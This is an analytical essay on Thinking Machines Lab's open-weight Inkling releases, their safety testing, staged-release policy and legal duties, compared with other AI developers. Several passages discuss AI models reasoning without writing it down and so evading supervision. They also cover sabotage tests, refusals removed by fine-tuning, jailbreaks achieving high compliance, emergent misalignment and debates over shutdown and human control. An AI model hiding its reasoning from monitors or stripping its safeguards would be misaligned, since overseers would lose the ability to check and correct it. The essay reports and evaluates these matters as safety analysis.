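Neither the model cards nor the policy post includes scores for the compliant versions or for the lab's own tests of CBRN and hacking ability. A developer has some reason to withhold details of what a model nearly managed, since they could help an attacker. But an overall score beside those of named models would give an attacker little help and would let readers judge what "comparable" means.

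The four testers' full reports and the lab's model spec do not appear to have been public by early December 2026. The founders had promised to share model specs, and the lab must have had one by July, because Scale AI tested Inkling against it. Without the spec, outsiders cannot tell what counted as a violation.

Simon Willison wrote the day after the launch that Inkling's card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs, and found "almost nothing of interest" in the even shorter document on training data. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin gave C+ grades to the public summary of Inkling's training data. It scored Thinking Machines highly on data processing but generally much lower on data scraped from the web. The founders had wanted to help alignment researchers by sharing datasets, and this vague description of the data falls far short of that aim.

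The legal terms caused confusion too. The lab publishes an acceptable use policy alongside the Apache licence, which does not contain the policy's restrictions. A user quoted in Hugging Face's *Apache-2.0 license clarification* read the policy as applying to both the weights and hosted access. The operator of an unofficial copy of Inkling says the policy is not part of the licence and offers the model without it. The answer matters to companies that review legal terms, but it is unlikely to deter criminals.

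### The argument from marginal risk

The lab justified both July releases by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they added beyond that of models already available. It concluded that neither model extended the range of dangerous abilities and that models of similar or greater strength in these areas were already free to download. If the tests were sound, this is a good reason to think that the July releases did little harm by themselves, since people could still have used GLM 5.2 if the lab had withheld Inkling.

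The argument works less well as a general rule, because every release raises the baseline for the next one. If twenty releases by various developers each increased some harmful ability by 5 per cent, each developer could reasonably call its own increase immaterial, but the total increase would be about 165 per cent. The lab has not defined "material", so outsiders cannot tell how large an increase would have stopped it from releasing the weights. The baseline also depends heavily on the least cautious developer with a strong model, whose release makes it easier for everyone else to justify a similar one.

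Thinking Machines calls a finding that a model does not advance dangerous capability "important but not sufficient". It also asked whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its customisability or its accessibility could make harmful abilities easier to use. These questions are sensible, but they still compare Inkling with what already exists. An absolute limit would name abilities that the lab will not release, whatever other developers have done. Such a limit would be useful when the lab is slightly ahead of other open models, because a test of marginal risk would permit another small increase in dangerous capability. However, a rival may publish an equivalent model the next day, in which case the lab would lose customers and protect nobody.

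### Opening models in stages

For stronger models, the lab proposes to assess both whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. Its main example is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that this model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. The lab wants defenders to get early access to such models so they can repair their systems, because attackers can use the same models to break into unrepaired ones.

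The lab plans to give a small group access to the model on its own servers first, then offer the public monitored access. The next stage, before any release of the weights, is fine-tuning through Tinker. This lets customers change the model's behaviour, which allows more misuse than hosted chat does, but the lab keeps control of the weights. Vetted safety researchers could also examine the model's internal workings, as researchers did with earlier open models when they discovered how easily refusals can be removed. The lab may stop at any stage. At each stage it intends to choose "the most open option the evidence supports", and a model it holds back may become safe to open later as defences improve.

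The lab acknowledges that every expansion of access for defenders also gives more people the chance to misuse the model. Moving slowly also carries a risk, because defenders would be preparing with an outdated model. The lab leaves the hardest decisions open, including what evidence justifies the next stage, how to measure readiness and what should halt a release. It promised a more detailed framework with "evaluations, access criteria, and stop conditions". That framework does not appear to have been published by early December, although the lab had by then released the weights of two more models. Until the framework exists, the lab alone decides what the evidence supports, and outsiders cannot check its decisions against a stated rule.

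### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The lab also hopes to make models whose weights are safer to release. It suggests that some dangerous abilities depend on particular facts, although many researchers assume that such abilities grow with general intelligence. In biology, much of the relevant knowledge consists of protocols, reagents and experimental results, which a model learns from specific documents and could not easily work out. A developer could leave those documents out of the training data. The lab cites *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by O'Brien and colleagues as early evidence that doing so lowers scores on tests of harmful capability and leaves unrelated abilities intact.

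If filtering dangerous material out of the training data works, it offers protection that refusals cannot, because removing a model's refusals does not supply the missing knowledge. The lab concedes that a capable model might work out what it never read, and that dangerous science may be too hard to separate from ordinary science. A model that can search the web could also look up some of the missing material. Hacking is a harder case than biology, because finding flaws to exploit takes much the same skill as finding flaws to fix, and the lab is training its models intensively to program. The lab mentions in Inkling's card that its data filtering may serve safety, but does not say whether it removed any CBRN material.

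The safety grants of 24 August address several of these problems by offering up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for research on open-weight models. Unlike the earlier interactivity grants, they include no cash. Suggested projects include classifiers that find hazardous documents without discarding much ordinary science, and safeguards that survive later fine-tuning. Another project would train a model in defensive security and measure how much the same training helps an attacker. The lab also wants to know when narrow training changes a model's behaviour broadly. In an effect called emergent misalignment, a model trained on one kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated situations, and a Tinker customer might conceivably cause something similar by accident.

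In *Safety Research Grants*, Thinking Machines set a deadline of 25 September, promised a review within a week and offered up to six months of support. It is unclear whether the lab has announced any recipients. The topics are well chosen, and the answers would directly help the lab because its release decisions already depend on some of them.

### One week for Inkling 2 Small

Inkling 2 Small was the first model Thinking Machines Lab released under the July policy. Customers could use and fine-tune it on Tinker from 5 November, before outside safety testing was finished, but its weights were closed. The lab planned to publish the weights the following week, after that testing and red-teaming, and by late November it listed them as open. Offering hosted access first fits the policy, since the lab can withdraw that access if testers find something serious.

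The new model, Inkling 2 Small, was also a large advance. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, scores models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gave the new model 31 on version 5.0.1 of the index, where it is 18 points ahead of Inkling-Small. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) had given the July models 40 and 41, but on version 4.1, so those scores are not directly comparable. Artificial Analysis expected Inkling 2 Small to become the highest-scoring open model from outside China.

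By that ranking, Chinese open models were at least as strong, so the lab could make the same marginal-risk argument as in July. But the open models available for comparison had become much stronger since then. In the ten-hour graphics-processor test, Inkling 2 Small solved about 12 more tasks than GLM 5.2, one of the strongest open models on the July card. This test does not measure dangerous abilities, but if the lab had finished Inkling 2 Small in July, it would have had less reason to assume that equally capable models were already available.

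A week is enough to finish tests already under way, and perhaps to notice blatant abuse or a broken safeguard, but it is too short for most of what the lab wants from a staged release. Defenders have to find flaws, write fixes and persuade others to install them, which often takes months. Careful attackers would also have had little reason to reveal themselves on a monitored server when they could expect to download the weights a few days later. The lab's grants give researchers up to six months for a project, a more realistic period for learning something new about a model's risks.

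The lab already had some experience of the model in public use, because programmers had tried early versions on OpenCode, a coding tool, under the name Fledge-Alpha. Thinking Machines describes that trial as a way to assess coding performance, so it is hard to know whether it produced any evidence about misuse. The lab also named the week of release before its outside testers had finished. It could have delayed, since it said only that it "intended" to publish then, but delaying after a bad result would have meant disappointing customers in public.

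### A laptop model that writes down less of its reasoning

On 20 November the lab released Inkling 2 Mini with its weights, without first offering it only as a hosted service. Mini is weaker than Inkling 2 Small, solving 48.2 per cent of tasks on the coding test DeepSWE compared with 72.1 per cent for the larger model. But Mini needs only about 20 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with at least 600 for the compressed version of Inkling and 180 for that of Inkling-Small. It can run offline on a laptop, where no provider can monitor it. Other small open models can too, so Mini may add little risk of unmonitored use. But the lab had named accessibility as a factor in July, and in four months it had cut the memory its models need thirtyfold.

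Mini is also unusual in running its middle layers three times for each token, which lets it do more reasoning per token. Constantin (2026), in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*, reports that a version without loops was 7.5 per cent cheaper to train but needed 140 per cent more computation in use to match the looped one, which makes the looped design commercially attractive. The disadvantage is that the model can do more reasoning without writing it down. Developers often read a model's written reasoning to check what it is doing, so a model that writes less of it may be harder to supervise.

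Thinking Machines pointed out this problem itself and, in *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), reported measuring it in a related research model whose number of loops can vary. Without written reasoning, this model could manage tasks of about 16 seconds with one pass through the middle layers and 37 seconds with three. With more loops, its written reasoning became shorter but stayed legible, and tests of sabotage showed no upward trend. Tasks of 37 seconds leave little room for an elaborate hidden plan, though performance on one reasoning test kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as the model had in training. The lab also released the research model, so outsiders can repeat these measurements and try more loops.

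## Comparison with other AI developers at the end of 2026

Thinking Machines Lab publishes more of its weights than most large American developers, but has written fewer rules about when it would withhold a model. Capability explains part of the difference. In July, Thinking Machines reported scores of 54.3 per cent for Inkling and 80.0 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software. A developer that far behind can more easily decide to release a model's weights, and has less need for elaborate safety measures. Its November model, Inkling 2 Small, was closer to the leaders, at least on the ten-hour graphics-processor test, where Thinking Machines reported that it solved about 54 of 69 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63.

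### Who opens weights, and after what tests

Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private. Google DeepMind releases the weights of its Gemma models but not those of Gemini, its main line. Artificial Analysis gave Inkling 2 Small the same score as Gemini 3.8 Flash, so Thinking Machines has opened a model about as capable as one that Google offers only as a service. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, opens its main models. OpenAI and Meta open some of theirs, and both have described the tests behind a release in more detail than Thinking Machines has.

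Thinking Machines credits OpenAI with the framework for its own fine-tuning tests. The precedent is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) by Wallace and colleagues, a study of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. The researchers trained a model to comply with harmful requests, then tried to make it as dangerous as they could. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating a threat and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on security puzzles in which it could write and run code. The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" danger level. It may have been slightly ahead of other open models in biology, but OpenAI still released gpt-oss.

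Thinking Machines reported only the first step, training Inkling to comply, and compared the result with other open models rather than with a fixed danger level. OpenAI's extra training matters because it approximates what a competent attacker would do with the weights. A fixed danger level avoids a problem with marginal-risk tests, whose baseline rises as other open models become more capable.

Meta took a simpler approach in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers an open programming model with 32 billion parameters. Meta compared it with three open models from 2025. Meta's model solved 10 of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles, while the others solved between 7 and 11. None of the four fully broke into any of ten practice machines. Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to add meaningfully to existing risks and rated the danger as "moderate".

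Meta did not fine-tune the model for harm because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is weak for open weights, because one expert can remove the refusals and share the altered model with everyone else. Meta acknowledged that some models described the steps of an attack without carrying them out, possibly because of their safety training, so the scores may understate what the models can do. Thinking Machines ran the harder test, but Meta published scores for each model, so readers can judge how close "comparable" is.

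### Thresholds and promised responses

A capability threshold names an ability that would make a model dangerous and ties it to a response, such as stronger security or a decision not to release. Four of the five developers compared here with Thinking Machines have published a document of this kind:

| Developer | Model weights | Published capability thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Open for all four Inkling models | None |
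| OpenAI | Open for gpt-oss, closed for its strongest models | Preparedness Framework |
| Anthropic | Closed | Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Google DeepMind | Open for Gemma, closed for Gemini | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Meta | Open for some models | Frontier AI Framework |
| DeepSeek | Open for its main models | None apparent |

Meta's 2025 framework bases its thresholds on concrete scenarios, such as a break-in, automated from start to finish, at a company whose network follows best security practice. Meta would not release a model that significantly helped someone to do this, and would stop developing one that uniquely made it possible. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level, and during development for one at the "Critical" level.

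When a developer writes down its risk thresholds, outsiders can dispute whether its models have crossed them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Thinking Machines has not set any thresholds, so outsiders cannot make this kind of criticism of Inkling 2 Small.

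The companies set these thresholds themselves and can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to its thresholds for both automated research and chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is marginal-risk reasoning again, although OpenAI at least has to say which requirements it is relaxing.

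Instead of thresholds, Thinking Machines has its July policy of opening models in stages, which the lab calls "not a complete release standard". It accepts that its approach must change as its models get closer to the frontier. The policy deals mainly with misuse after release, while OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also covers earlier stages, with isolated environments for models during research and close monitoring when staff use them. Thinking Machines tested Inkling for deception and sabotage and found it "materially below frontier capabilities", so the danger from the lab's internal use is probably small for now.

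Strong open models like DeepSeek's form the baseline for Thinking Machines' marginal-risk argument. On DeepSWE, a coding test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 77.0 per cent and Inkling 2 Small 72.1. In its 2025 *Nature* paper on an earlier model, R1, DeepSeek acknowledged that users could remove a public model's protections by fine-tuning it, and rated R1's built-in safety as moderate. Thinking Machines' test therefore depends in practice on a company that does not appear to have said what would make it withhold the weights of a stronger model.

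### Legal duties for a model of Inkling's size

Some laws use the amount of computation in training as a rough sign of danger. A common estimate for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, multiplies the number of active parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when training corrects it. Inkling has 41 billion active parameters, and Thinking Machines Lab trained it on 45 trillion tokens:

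6 × (41 × 10⁹) × (45 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

This is an estimate, not a figure from the lab, and it leaves out reinforcement learning and all other later training.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Inkling's pretraining alone seems to exceed that threshold by about 11 per cent. A modest error in the formula could erase that margin, but later training also counts towards the total, so Inkling is more likely than not above the threshold. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft or tampering. These duties also apply to openly released models, although open release exempts weaker models from some of the Act's paperwork.

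Thinking Machines could contest the classification, because the Act lets a provider argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk given its particular characteristics. The lab's evidence that Inkling trails frontier models would be relevant. It is not clear whether the lab has notified the Commission or made this argument.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that helps developers show they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework that defines levels of risk and criteria for accepting them, which is much of what Thinking Machines has promised but not yet published. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused. Thinking Machines was not on the Commission's list of signatories in August 2025, when it had no model of its own, and it is unclear whether it has signed since. Inkling's model card has headings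 such as "General information", "Model properties" and "Methods of distribution" that closely match the code's documentation form, so the lab evidently had the European rules in mind when it wrote the card.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Inkling's pretraining used about a ninth of that, so later training would have had to use about eight times as much computation as pretraining to reach the threshold. The law also requires a published safety framework only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It therefore almost certainly does not require the lab to publish one because of Inkling.

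Training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. Inkling 2 Small is stronger than Inkling but has only 17 billion active parameters, so it would need about 98 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Inkling, to cross the EU's compute threshold through pretraining alone. Thinking Machines describes the model's reinforcement learning run as large, which might make up the difference. Without the compute totals, outsiders cannot tell whether Inkling 2 Small carries more or fewer legal duties than Inkling.

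### Who gets to publish the criticism

The four organisations tested Inkling before its release, but the public has only the lab's summary of their findings. Anthropic's arrangement with METR produced a fuller account. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals of their own. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because the company's training or safeguards would have prevented the harm. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public, they also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker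 than the published evidence suggested.

A company could have summarized all this as "METR agreed that the risk was low", which would be accurate but leave out most of what a reader needs to know. The lab's summary may be more complete than that, but only the testers' own reports could show how confident the testers were in their findings.

METR's independence has limits too. It based the October review solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. METR was allowed to say so and listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also given METR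 access, by joining Anthropic in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the companies.

It would be excessive to expect all of this from a much smaller company with weaker models. Publishing the four reports, with dangerous details removed, would be much cheaper than hosting a team of evaluators.

Open weights also allow a kind of outside scrutiny that no closed developer offers. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several DeepSeek models and found that one of them complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking method. The center didn't need DeepSeek's permission because the weights were public. Anyone with enough hardware can test Inkling the same way, and a laptop is enough for Inkling 2 Mini. Outsiders can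 use such tests to check the lab's conclusions, but only after release, when a bad result can no longer keep the weights private.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, an independent rating, did not include Thinking Machines in its December 2025 edition, when the company had not yet released a model of its own. That edition graded eight companies, including the five developers compared with Thinking Machines here, and gave its highest grade, a C+, to Anthropic and OpenAI. It is unclear whether a later edition has added Thinking Machines.

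### Whose values a model should carry

All these developers say they want people to stay in control of AI, but they differ over which people. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its models' behaviour. Users' instructions are ordinarily the best guide to what they want, but OpenAI sets boundaries that users cannot move. Under Thinking Machines' decentralized alignment, owners train their own values into the weights, and no developer sets the outer limits. If a user wants help defrauding a pensioner, OpenAI's model should refuse regardless of the user's values, but a model that its owner has trained might help.

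OpenAI's approach has a single point of control, a weakness Thinking Machines criticised in July, and OpenAI reorganised its whole spec in one October update. But the spec is public, so people can object to changes. Thinking Machines has not published the spec it used to test Inkling, which makes its choices harder to challenge than OpenAI's.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for AI gives control to authorised people and ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Thinking Machines wants its models to know when to act alone and when to ask, but has published no comparable rule about shutdown. If it trained Inkling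 to follow such a rule, an owner could still remove that behaviour with further training.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, an older statement from the period of its o1 model, proposed remote monitoring, secure containment and fail-safes for AI that runs on personal devices. Inkling 2 Mini can run offline, where the lab can't control it but the user can shut it down. The user's ability to shut it down is probably enough of a safeguard for a laptop model of its present ability, but would be a poor one for a model that could copy itself to other machines.

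In November, AI developers publicly disputed whether humans should keep control of decisions. In *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026), Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, both said humans should stay in charge. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Newsweek that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering free will, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task such as driving a car. Thinking Machines would also let a machine do whatever it can do reliably alone, so its stated view of autonomy is close to Amodei's. More distinctively, it claims that many owners, rather than a few developers, should decide what values AI has.

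In its July essay, Thinking Machines objected to models inheriting preferences from one another. Five days later, Axios reported that the lab had used data from existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in the final phase of Inkling's training. Inkling may therefore have inherited some of Kimi's preferences. The lab could measure this by putting the same moral and political questions to Kimi, to Inkling and to versions of Inkling that customers have fine-tuned.
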